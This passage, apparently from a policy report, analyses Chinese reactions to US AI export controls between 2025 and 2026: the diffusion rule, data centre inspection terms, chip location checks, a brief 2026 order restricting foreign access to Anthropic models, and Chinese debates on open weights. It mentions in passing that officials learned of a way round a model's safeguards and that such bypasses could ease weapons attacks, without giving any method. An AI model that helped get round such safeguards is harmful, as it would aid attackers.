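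Cao translated, without softening, passages that a Chinese official might dislike. These include the statement that the 2022 controls were meant to limit China's ability to threaten American security, and the charge that certain foreign militaries and intelligence services would use AI to monitor citizens in disregard of human rights. In the list of favoured destinations, he wrote "Taiwan" without the wording that Chinese official style normally requires to mark it as part of China.

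The note does not mention that Washington had decided to drop the rule. Cao may have finished before 13 May, since translating and editing such a technical text takes time. CCID may also have thought the translation was still useful, because the rule remained in the regulations and BIS had promised a replacement.

The contrast with MOFCOM's language may partly reflect the kind of document this is. It was the 690th issue of a series, and translators of foreign regulations usually avoid polemics. It is also a single case, and there is no record of what its readers concluded. Still, it shows that a government think tank considered the American reasoning worth presenting to senior officials in some detail. If the ministries continued to ignore the misuse argument after May 2025, lack of information was probably not the reason.

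### What became of the weight control

None of the May statements from MOFCOM and the Foreign Ministry discussed what would happen to the weight control, and the state press said little about it. Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025) recalled that MOFCOM had objected in January to controls on "model parameters", but did not say what would now happen to them. Its one Chinese expert, Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, talked about other countries' right to choose alternatives to American technology. China Daily's editorial repeated the monopoly charge, saying that the rule would have made progress in AI "a privilege of the US", but the only part of the rule it described was the three tiers for buying chips.

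The suspension mattered most to Chinese companies that trained large closed models abroad on American chips. BIS had stopped enforcing the requirement to get a licence before bringing the weights home, which ijiwei had identified as a compliance risk in January. The warning about training Chinese models on American chips partly offset this relief because it gave foreign data centre owners a reason to question Chinese customers. A company with an ordinary commercial model was still better off than it would have been under 4E091.

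Chinese officials had little to gain from pointing this out. Doing so would have credited Washington with a concession during a trade dispute and drawn attention to Chinese companies' use of American chips overseas. The weight control had also never taken full effect, whereas Huawei was already selling the chips that BIS had warned against.

Chinese lawyers returned to the subject, but in September 2025 Duan and colleagues told their clients that American restrictions on AI were still based mainly on the two earlier rounds of chip rules.

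## Data centre security terms as a question of sovereignty, July 2025 to March 2026

When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement, but none had appeared by the end of the year. The rule's conditions on foreign data centres came back, first in chip deals with Gulf states and then in a draft regulation that journalists saw in March 2026. Some Chinese scholars now made a new complaint, that a country could pay for a data centre on its own soil and still have to run it on American terms.

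### The export programme and the Gulf deals

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American AI "technology stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and applications sold together. In *美发布“AI行动计划”应对中国竞争* ("US issues 'AI Action Plan' to meet Chinese competition"), published in the Chinese edition of Global Times, Ni Hao and Wu Ming (2025) wrote that Washington wanted its technology to become the foundation of AI worldwide. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied the next day that countries should share the benefits of AI instead of stressing confrontation.

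The order led to the American AI Exports Program, which belongs to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion arm. On 16 March 2026 the department invited groups of companies to propose export packages during a 90-day period starting on 1 April. A package could include hardware, storage, models, cybersecurity measures and applications, according to *US to Seek ‘Full-Stack’ AI Export Package Proposals From April 1* (Kim, 2026). Approved groups could get priority in export licence reviews and federal credit programmes.

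IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the department received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected. It had chosen 33 groups by November, when the programme was called American SI Exports, for "super intelligence" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). These figures count sellers, so they are weak evidence of how many governments want to buy.

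A package that combines hardware with a closed model could put the model's weights on a foreign server. The suspended diffusion rule had tried to control this.

Meanwhile the Gulf states negotiated their own terms. Even after the diffusion rule ended, older rules still required a licence for chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the department attached security and reporting requirements, and that it had first pressed the UAE to make the investments it had promised.

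### The draft of March 2026

On 5 March 2026 Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted a licence requirement for AI chips that covered almost the whole world. Alper and Nellis, who described the document for Reuters, found that its conditions grew with the size of the installation:

- **Under 1,000 chips.** Even these could need a licence. For an exemption, the exporter had to monitor the chips, and the buyer had to run software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
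- **Up to 100,000 chips.** The buyer's government had to give assurances to Washington.
- **Up to 200,000 chips.** American export control officials might also visit.
- **200,000 chips or more.** The foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

The trade magazine Capacity reported that the first step is counted in Nvidia GB300s. By the conversion in CSIS's study of the diffusion rule, one GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s. The step at 1,000 chips therefore equals about 3,800 H100s, more than twice what a buyer in the middle group could have received without a licence in 2025. The step at 200,000 equals about 760,000 H100s, more than twice the largest allotment for an approved operator.

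The draft was therefore looser than the diffusion rule on quantities, but it covered close partners such as Britain and Japan, which the diffusion rule had largely exempted. According to Alper and Nellis, it left out model weights.

The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new rules. It promised not to return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", and said it wanted to formalise the approach of its Gulf deals. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reports that a senior White House official disowned the draft rules.

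On 13 March the US Commerce Department withdrew its planned rule on AI chip exports. According to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, a former official thought the administration was divided over how to combine AI supremacy with national security. The call for export packages followed three days later.

### The Fudan analysis

Yao Xu, who runs a centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the researcher Li Chenyao published the fullest Chinese response on 24 March. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) treats the abandoned draft and the current programme as separate policies. Yao and Li thought the draft was still worth studying because its ideas could return.

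They called the Biden framework "largely defensive" and its successors more aggressive and transactional. They thought Washington was moving towards a worldwide licensing system in which a country might need White House approval to build important digital infrastructure or train a frontier model.

Yao and Li examined the draft's tiers one by one and expected even small buyers to face detailed checks on their business history, funding and ownership. They also said that General Prohibition 10, which BIS had used against Huawei's chips, could expose service providers as well as buyers to penalties.

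Yao and Li wrote that medium-sized projects would need prior approval, probably through a process modelled on the validated end user system. Applicants would have to disclose the purpose of their data centre, their business model, the customers renting their computing power and the architecture of the models. Yao and Li called this "largely one-way" transparency. Companies that refused would probably get no chips, but agreeing could lose them their customers' trust.

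They then argued that the Commerce Department might claim the right to send officials into foreign data centres to inspect servers and read operating logs. The centres would remain on the host country's territory, but Washington would increasingly treat them as an American "enclave". Their example was Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300 chips. Under the diffusion rule, a British company could have bought those chips without a licence, so the case illustrates the new burden on allies well. It is a weaker example of lost sovereignty because the computing power was already going to an American customer.

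For the largest projects, Yao and Li focused on "matching investment", which they described as a way to make countries send capital back to the United States in return for the right to build top-tier computing centres. Their precedent was the UAE, which they said had accepted American security terms, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and had promised to invest about 1.4 trillion dollars in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

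Yao and Li saw the exports programme as a more flexible route to similar influence, since Washington would no longer need to examine every project if it could choose the suppliers. They interpreted the relaxed policy on chip sales to China similarly, arguing that a complete ban would push Chinese companies to replace American chips sooner, whereas limited sales might keep them behind. CICIR, by contrast, forecast that controls would only tighten.

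### What was new in the draft

Yao and Li mixed reported terms with conjecture, which they usually marked with "may" or "would likely". The table separates their account from the 2025 rule and from what Reuters reported.

| Subject | January 2025 rule | Reuters on the 2026 draft | Yao and Li's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences for close partners | Largely exempt | Required | Required |
| Assurances from the host government | Part of national approval | Required for up to 100,000 chips | Required above 200,000, possibly with sensitive information |
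| Inspection | Operator opens records to BIS, on site if asked | Possible visits for up to 200,000 chips | Officials check servers and operating logs |
| Customers | Operators with national approval report them | Not mentioned | Operator discloses customers, business model and model architecture |
| Location of chips | Operators with national approval must be able to prove it | Exporter monitors small installations | Possible location checks in the chips |
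| Investment in the United States | None | Possible condition at 200,000 chips, or security guarantees instead | Required above 200,000, as well as security assurances |
| Security of model weights | Detailed terms | None | Not discussed |

The enclave argument depends on inspection and customer disclosure, but both were already in the rule that Yao and Li called defensive, and both predate it. When the Biden administration opened the validated end user system to data centres in October 2024, it provided for on-site reviews and assurances from host governments, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might also have to give BIS detailed information about their customers. If these terms turn a data centre into an enclave, they first did so under Biden, although mostly for companies outside the favoured group.

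The request for investment and the extension of licensing to allies support the word "transactional" much better. The Commerce Department presented the Gulf deals as its model. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop chips from reaching China, but that its global scope raised concerns about "negotiation leverage with allies". Yao and Li wrote that a country would have to provide both investment and security guarantees, which makes the bargain look harsher than in Reuters' account, where the two were alternatives.

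Calling the Biden rule "defensive" is also surprising, given what Chinese officials had said in January 2025. Yao and Li wrote that under Trump, American policy was extending "from risk control" to wider economic and strategic interests. They didn't specify the risks, but the phrase implies that the earlier policy had a security purpose, which Guo had left out when talking of depriving developing countries.

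"Enclave" is an overstatement in legal terms. An American inspector can enter a foreign data centre because the operator agreed to it in exchange for chips, and the host country's courts and police keep their powers. The argument is stronger when it concerns dependence on supply. An operator that refuses inspection loses its supply of chips, and that threat may be enough to make it comply if it has no comparable supplier.

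The complaint about one-way disclosure is better supported. In a passage that CCID Think Tank translated in 2025, BIS wrote that a worldwide licence requirement would let the American government see where advanced chips were, who used them and for what. The exports programme adds a conflict of interest that Yao and Li did not mention, because the Commerce Department would collect foreign operators' customer lists while helping American companies sell competing services.

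### The security case for inspecting foreign data centres

A thief could copy the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in less than half an hour over an ordinary ten-gigabit connection. The 2025 security terms were meant to prevent such theft, but someone has to check that operators comply, because a company that saves money by neglecting security has little reason to report itself.

Customer disclosure also matters because a Chinese company that can't import chips may be able to rent them abroad. Yao and Li gave the example of Megaspeed, a company founded in 2023 that bought chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia, put them in local data centres and leased the computing power to foreign customers. Within three years it was among the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They used the case to show that companies get around American controls, but it is also a good reason for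 BIS to ask data centres who their customers are.

None of the Chinese scholars discussed here answered the argument about stolen weights, and Yao and Li did not mention weights at all. CCID translated the argument in detail but added no comment.

Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026) came closest to discussing the security of model weights in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), an article on Trump's AI strategy in the journal Contemporary China and World. They worried about misuse and loss of control, and cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find several software flaws and combine them into a complete attack with only simple guidance from a user. They blamed the Trump administration for putting power ahead of safety. But they did not ask how to protect such a model's weights, which would be at risk in a badly guarded data centre in any country.

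Defenders of sovereignty could reasonably answer that protecting weights requires a competent inspector, but not necessarily an American one. The 2025 rule already relied on accredited outside assessors for its yearly computer security check, and a host country's regulator could do similar work if Washington trusted it. This would not settle BIS's concerns about Chinese customers or missing chips, but it would allow weights to be protected without giving Americans access to commercial secrets.

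The March draft is harder to defend on these grounds because it had no terms for model weights. Its security case was mainly about keeping chips out of China.

### Chip location checks

Chinese officials had objected to chip tracking well before the draft. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for explanations and supporting documents, and noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators suggested that other American chips could face similar investigations.

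In the following weeks the authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025).

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay where they are allowed to be. One method is to send a chip a message from a server at a known location and measure how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The test gives a rough position without revealing what the chip is calculating.

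A function that switches the chip off remotely would be different and much more dangerous. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, points out that the bill's text rules out kill switches and backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contained either. The Chinese regulator's suspicion was still reasonable as a matter of procedure, because a government cannot easily verify such a denial from outside the company.

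Yao and Li made the more practical objection that even if a chip is verified to be in Malaysia, someone in another country can use it over the internet. They were right about this limit, and Washington issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. Based on the bill, they also feared that a research institute in Europe or Asia could lose its exemption if its servers moved. The software that the March draft reportedly required in small installations would have given them a stronger case, because it restricts what owners can do with the chips as well as where they keep them.

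### Dependence without inspectors

Cai and Wang argued that adopting American AI technology weakens a country's sovereignty even without inspectors. Chips, data centres and AI systems are difficult to replace once installed, they wrote, so a government that builds on the American stack also accepts American technical standards and loses its voice on supply chains and the handling of data. In their account, Trump had stopped choosing partners by shared values, and any country willing to adopt American technology and follow American export rules could qualify. They wrote that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were joining because of the money and energy they could offer.

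This fits the exports programme better than the enclave argument does, because the programme works through sales. But a country that builds on Huawei's chips would also find them hard to replace. Cai and Wang recommended that China cooperate more closely with developing countries on technology and standards, and did not consider whether this cooperation could create the same kind of dependence.

In the United States, CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) also argues that the programme's success may depend on whether it can meet other countries' demands for control over their own AI. Yao and Li predicted that American gatekeeping would eventually split AI development into a closed American camp and another that had to develop independently. CSIS had thought the diffusion rule might cause a similar split, with a group of middle-tier countries building a less advanced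 stack of their own that relied heavily on open models, many of them Chinese.

Chinese companies abroad face these controls too. A July 2026 report from the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics describes American policy that year as moving from restriction to relaxation and then back to tightening. It treats the controls as a business risk to manage, and advises companies to prepare for limits on cloud services, demands to prove where their technology came from, and security reviews by their customers' industries.

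The UAE soon provided a test of Yao and Li's prediction. On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the country into the same export group as long-standing NATO allies. According to Just Security, G42 could now buy advanced chips and host frontier models without the earlier security conditions, which left Washington with less information and less authority to protect model weights there. The UAE made no visible new security commitments in return.

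That is hard to reconcile with a steady American effort to place inspectors in foreign data centres. It fits the transactional reading better, although Just Security said the United States had received remarkably little. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners.

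## The June 2026 order restricting access to finished models

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' use of American AI models over the internet, which the diffusion rule had not done. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for all its customers. The department lifted the order after 18 days, but by then Chinese scholars and journalists were describing a new stage in American export controls.

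### The suspension and the return

Anthropic had announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from general use. A few days before the order, it released Fable 5. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen) describes Fable 5 as the public-facing version of Mythos. Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed people in the industry, and Fable 5 came with safeguards against such use.

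The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreign governments. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so American customers lost access too, although the order did not require that.

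Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only a few known, minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could yet block every such method, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

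The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw it. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), carried by Dawn, Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another account, from a single source, that officials worried a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities.

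On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes. Customers abroad regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to the risk analysis company RANE, the administration had pressured OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. OpenAI was complying with a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal order. Access to GPT-5.6 also depended on government approval instead of nationality, so most American customers had to wait as well.

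### How the order differed from the weight control

The 2025 rule restricted who could hold a model's weights, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access itself as an export.

| | Weight control of January 2025 (4E091) | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending the weights of a closed model abroad | Giving any foreign person access to the model |
| Trigger | 10^26 or more training operations | Concern about cyber capability |
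| Companies from the 18 partners | Could receive weights under a licence exception | Needed a licence |
| Foreign employees | Mostly exempt | Covered at first |
| Developers affected | All those with a model that met the definition | Anthropic only |
| Legal form | Published regulation | Unpublished letter to one company |
| Application | Never enforced | In force for 18 days |

One objection to the 2025 rule was that training compute is a poor measure of danger. The 2026 order addresses this objection, because officials acted on what they thought a model could do. But they published no test of that ability, so other developers could not tell which of their own models might be restricted next, as they could with a compute threshold.

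According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not cover. The department relied partly on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and also on a regulation about military-intelligence users in named countries, including China and Russia.

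Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that concern to require licences for every foreigner in the world. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order.

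As a more orderly alternative, the lawyers suggested that BIS define the technical features that worried it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know what was restricted.

In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser called the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. It was the first such control the government enforced, but the regulations already contained one, 4E091.

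### The reading in *Science & Technology Review*

The fullest Chinese account of the order appeared in *Science & Technology Review*, a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's main organisation for scientists. In *当AI模型被按下暂停键* ("When AI models are put on pause"), Huang Wenguang (2026) wrote that American restrictions had until then mainly covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing, but now extended to access to models.

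Huang left the 2025 weight control out of this sequence. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey in Britain, included it, tracing the controls from chips to weights to models. Huang's version is fair as a history of what the United States enforced, but it omits that the June order reversed BIS's 2025 decision to leave access to models unrestricted.

Huang argued that access to a frontier model no longer depended only on a contract between a company and its customer, but could also depend on nationality, location, partner status and security checks. In Huang's view, Washington was considering a tiered system in which Americans and trusted partners would get advanced capabilities first and other countries would face various limits. Models would stay in the cloud but take on some of the geopolitical character of advanced chips. The exemption for Mythos 5 and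 the limited release of GPT-5.6 fit this description, but the return of Fable 5 to customers around the world does not.

The article gave the security case much more weight than China's ministries had in January 2025. Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Huang that American policymakers worried about people bypassing a model's safeguards because this could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks easier. Zhang Xi called that a serious threat to national security and said a government might have grounds to restrict a model that could not withstand attempts to bypass its safeguards in high-risk areas.

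Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, thought restricting access could improve security somewhat by keeping automated tools from unskilled attackers and slowing the spread of attack techniques. But determined attackers could turn to open models and underground tools, while honest researchers, small companies' security teams and volunteers who maintain open software lost a useful tool, so the restriction could weaken defenders more than attackers. Zhang also thought the American rules mixed security judgements with geopolitical aims, and wanted real security problems kept separate from commercial competition and technological blockades.

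Zhang Xiaohan's argument is a more careful version of the charge Chinese officials made in 2025. Zhang accepted that the danger was real but objected to what Washington had added to it. The order's reach supports this objection, because a concern about a few countries' intelligence services does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Norway. The department could answer that an account in Norway can be shared or resold, but it did not argue this publicly.

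Huang was less convincing about a possible commercial motive. Huang cited American press reports that Amazon had raised concerns about the models with officials, and suggested that the dispute had spread from technical judgement to competition between companies. But Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, as Huang noted, so it also stood to lose from the suspension.

Huang expected foreign model services to become less reliable for China. Companies and research institutes had used them for programming, scientific computing, drug design and cyber defence, and a change in American policy could now interrupt that work without warning. The order itself took little access away from Chinese customers who followed Anthropic's terms. Global Times reported in September 2025 that Claude was not available to users in China and that Anthropic had just barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services.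 Anthropic's stated reason, that Chinese entities might use its technology to serve hostile military and intelligence services, was similar to the one Lutnick gave nine months later.

### Quiet officials and a critical think tank

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the diffusion rule within hours, but it does not appear to have commented on the June order. According to the Foreign Ministry's transcripts, spokesperson Lin Jian took no questions about the order from 15 to 17 June, the first three working days after the suspension. On 17 June Lin repeated the usual complaint that the US overstretches the concept of national security, but he was answering a question about a US trade blacklist.

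The ministries remained interested in American technology controls. On 4 June MOFCOM had condemned new US steps to close loopholes in American chip rules, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 27 July the ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony". That phrase is close to the monopoly charge, but the ministry was responding to threats of sanctions over the alleged distillation of American models. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called the practice common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

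Both of those disputes affected Chinese companies directly. The June order mainly hurt an American company and its customers elsewhere, so Chinese officials may have seen no reason to intervene. A trade promotion centre run by the Shenzhen city government did list the order in its weekly bulletin of 22 June, along with an American export case against the German company Bosch and a rule change on toy drones.

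The Chinese press was less restrained. *The U.S. government prohibits foreigners from using Fable 5* (Xiong, 2026), a report for Tencent's technology news service, presented the affair as a rare confrontation between a government and a company. Feng Yujing, a reporter for Xinhua, wrote that it had raised fears of relying too much on American AI, and that countries including Canada and France were building up their own. In China Daily, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu, 2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics and called the attempt to restrict AI with old-fashioned export controls "both naive and futile".

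Yao Xu, who had written about the draft chip rule in March, and Guo Borui responded to the order on 15 June. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) is mostly about Anthropic and an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the day before the order. Amodei wanted independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government to be able to block dangerous ones. He also called for a coalition of democracies to lead in AI and for tighter controls on chips.

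Yao and Guo argued that Anthropic's talk of safety served its business. They said it reassured investors before a possible stock market listing, and that compulsory testing would be little burden to Anthropic, which already tested its models heavily, but harder on start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Their criticism of safety language is aimed at an American company rather than the American government.

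The argument about testing depends on how high the threshold is. If it were as high as 10^26 operations, few universities or small start-ups would come near it, and a well-funded competitor could afford the tests. A much lower threshold would better support Yao and Guo's point, but they did not specify a level.

They also criticised Amodei for proposing to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, arguing that a real concern for humanity would not stop at the American border. But by their own summary, the proposal came from a passage on protecting citizens from their own government, where a domestic limit makes sense.

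Yao and Guo's argument about the order was better supported. They described Amodei's essay as an attempt to move closer to the Trump administration, which cut off Anthropic's foreign customers a day after the essay appeared. They concluded that a company that ties itself to national strategy may suffer for doing so. That conclusion also makes it harder to see the American government and its AI companies as partners in a single plan for monopoly.

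### What the order implies for the monopoly charge

Neither Huang nor Yao and Guo linked the order to the diffusion rule. Yao's omission is striking because his March article had compared the Biden framework with later policy in some detail. Han Kun's 2026 client note came closer to making the link by placing chips and finished models in one sequence. None of these sources presented the order as proof that Washington had wanted a monopoly on frontier models since January 2025.

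They had reason for caution, because the pursuit of a commercial monopoly does not explain the order well. A monopolist wants customers, but Lutnick's letter stopped Anthropic from selling its best products to anyone outside the United States, including close allies. His department was also collecting proposals for its AI exports programme at the time. The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to GMT8 Press' *EU Commission spokesperson* (2026).

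The order likely benefited Anthropic's competitors, some of them Chinese. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, pointed to cheaper models from China, and RANE warned that limits on American models could give Chinese developers a victory. About two weeks after the order ended, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose weights no government could recall once people had downloaded them.

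The order nevertheless strengthened another part of the Chinese case. In January 2025 the best answer to Guo Jiakun's complaint about depriving developing countries was that people everywhere could still use American models through apps and APIs. In June 2026 software companies in Vietnam and France that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight. Their access had depended on US policy, which Washington changed with a single letter.

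Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that the government could withdraw a frontier model without notice, and that customers would usually have no contractual remedy. They compared the order to closing a chokepoint, a term that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use for a state's power to cut others off from a network it controls. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries in this position may turn to Chinese AI.

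Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of close ties with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski thought AI could lead to the same costly duplication. They added that China could also restrict its companies' future models. Beijing published draft controls of its own that October.

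The order is evidence against the idea that Washington was protecting American companies' sales, and strong evidence that it could decide who used their models. It also supports the narrower claim that American policy aimed to keep frontier AI from China, since Lutnick cited Chinese military intelligence as a reason for the order. But a letter from the Trump administration cannot show why Biden's officials had controlled model weights.

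The order was also not clearly part of a long-term plan. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile and says the reversals damaged global safety and governance. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it. That dispute, or a hurried response to a security report, would explain the order at least as well as a strategy to dominate the industry.

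### Xiao Qian on security and openness

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had taken a more conciliatory position shortly before the order. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) responded to American complaints about distillation. It appeared in the South China Morning Post on 22 April, and the centre republished it on 2 May.

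Xiao argued that American policy had moved from AI safety, including ethical risks and harm from algorithms, towards strategic competition and control of technology. In Xiao's account, policymakers were still concerned about safety, and were not simply using it as a cover story, but they increasingly fused it with national security.

The essay still contains much of the Chinese complaint. Xiao warned that security arguments could become "tools of exclusion", that companies with leading systems could use capability controls to consolidate their advantage, and that developing countries would have to choose between joining someone else's technological system and spending years building their own. But Xiao saw the task as balancing security with openness, and did not ask the United States to abandon controls. Xiao also argued that the rivalry made talks on military AI and infrastructure security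 more urgent, and acknowledged that China had an interest in keeping AI development open internationally.

Xiao did not explain how to tell a justified restriction from an exclusionary one, and the June order shows how hard that can be. The order arose from concern about what a model could do, which is a better security reason than the size of a training run, but it then sorted users by nationality. Dai Jiarun, another Fudan researcher whom Huang interviewed, came closer to a test by proposing to grade models by their capabilities and then assess the whole system, including the tools a model can use, the data it can reach and its network permissions. Under such published grades, the Commerce Department would have had to show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

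## China's draft controls on AI models and the formal end of the US weight control, August to November 2026

On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on its most powerful AI models. The draft set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same number BIS had chosen in January 2025 for the US control on model weights. On 19 November BIS deleted that control and instead restricted chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

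### The summer debate over open weights

Chinese developers had published a series of strong open models, including Kimi K3 in July. Developers cannot recall weights once they publish them, and some Chinese scholars wanted the state to decide which models were too dangerous to release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing support for a tiered system in which developers would publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

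Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed one version in May, at a round table held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open technology would only have to file with regulators. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affected national security would normally stay unpublished.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a "negative list" that would bar developers from publishing a model if its weights would help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. BIS had named similar dangers in January 2025 but had exempted all published weights from its controls, so Huang's proposal was stricter than the American rule in that respect.

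The case for publishing weights rested partly on China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. Open weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models.

The law professor Zhang Huibin and a co-author, Xu Lei, added an argument about sovereignty. They argued that a government using a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can lose the service at any time. A closed model from a domestic company keeps the data at home, but the company can still withdraw it. Only a government that holds the weights avoids both problems. Zhang and Xu therefore valued the permanence of released weights, which had worried BIS.

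They also observed that American law treats uploading weights as publication, so American regulators would find it hard to stop Chinese open models from spreading. Zhang expected countries that adopted Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo had criticised the American AI stack for spreading American standards in the same way.

An engineer at the Chinese AI company Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication changed little, because most people lacked the hardware to run the best models on a dangerous scale and the United States had stronger models anyway. This argument is more convincing for rival governments than for criminals, who may be able to rent enough chips for a single attack.

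In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), a China specialist at Stanford University, doubted that fear of dissidents would turn Beijing against open-weight models, because the authorities already watch the internet closely. Better tools for cyberattacks, or proof that a model had helped someone create a pathogen, seemed more likely to lead to controls. Officials could respond without banning open releases, for instance by requiring developers to keep dangerous information out of the training data. The best Chinese open models were roughly six months behind the leading American models, so Beijing could expect to see trouble in the United States first.

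By July, Chinese officials had already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. They also asked whether to stop foreign factories such as TSMC's from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cites two sources as saying that some Chinese officials feared the United States would use Claude Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software.

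### The draft catalogue of 16 October

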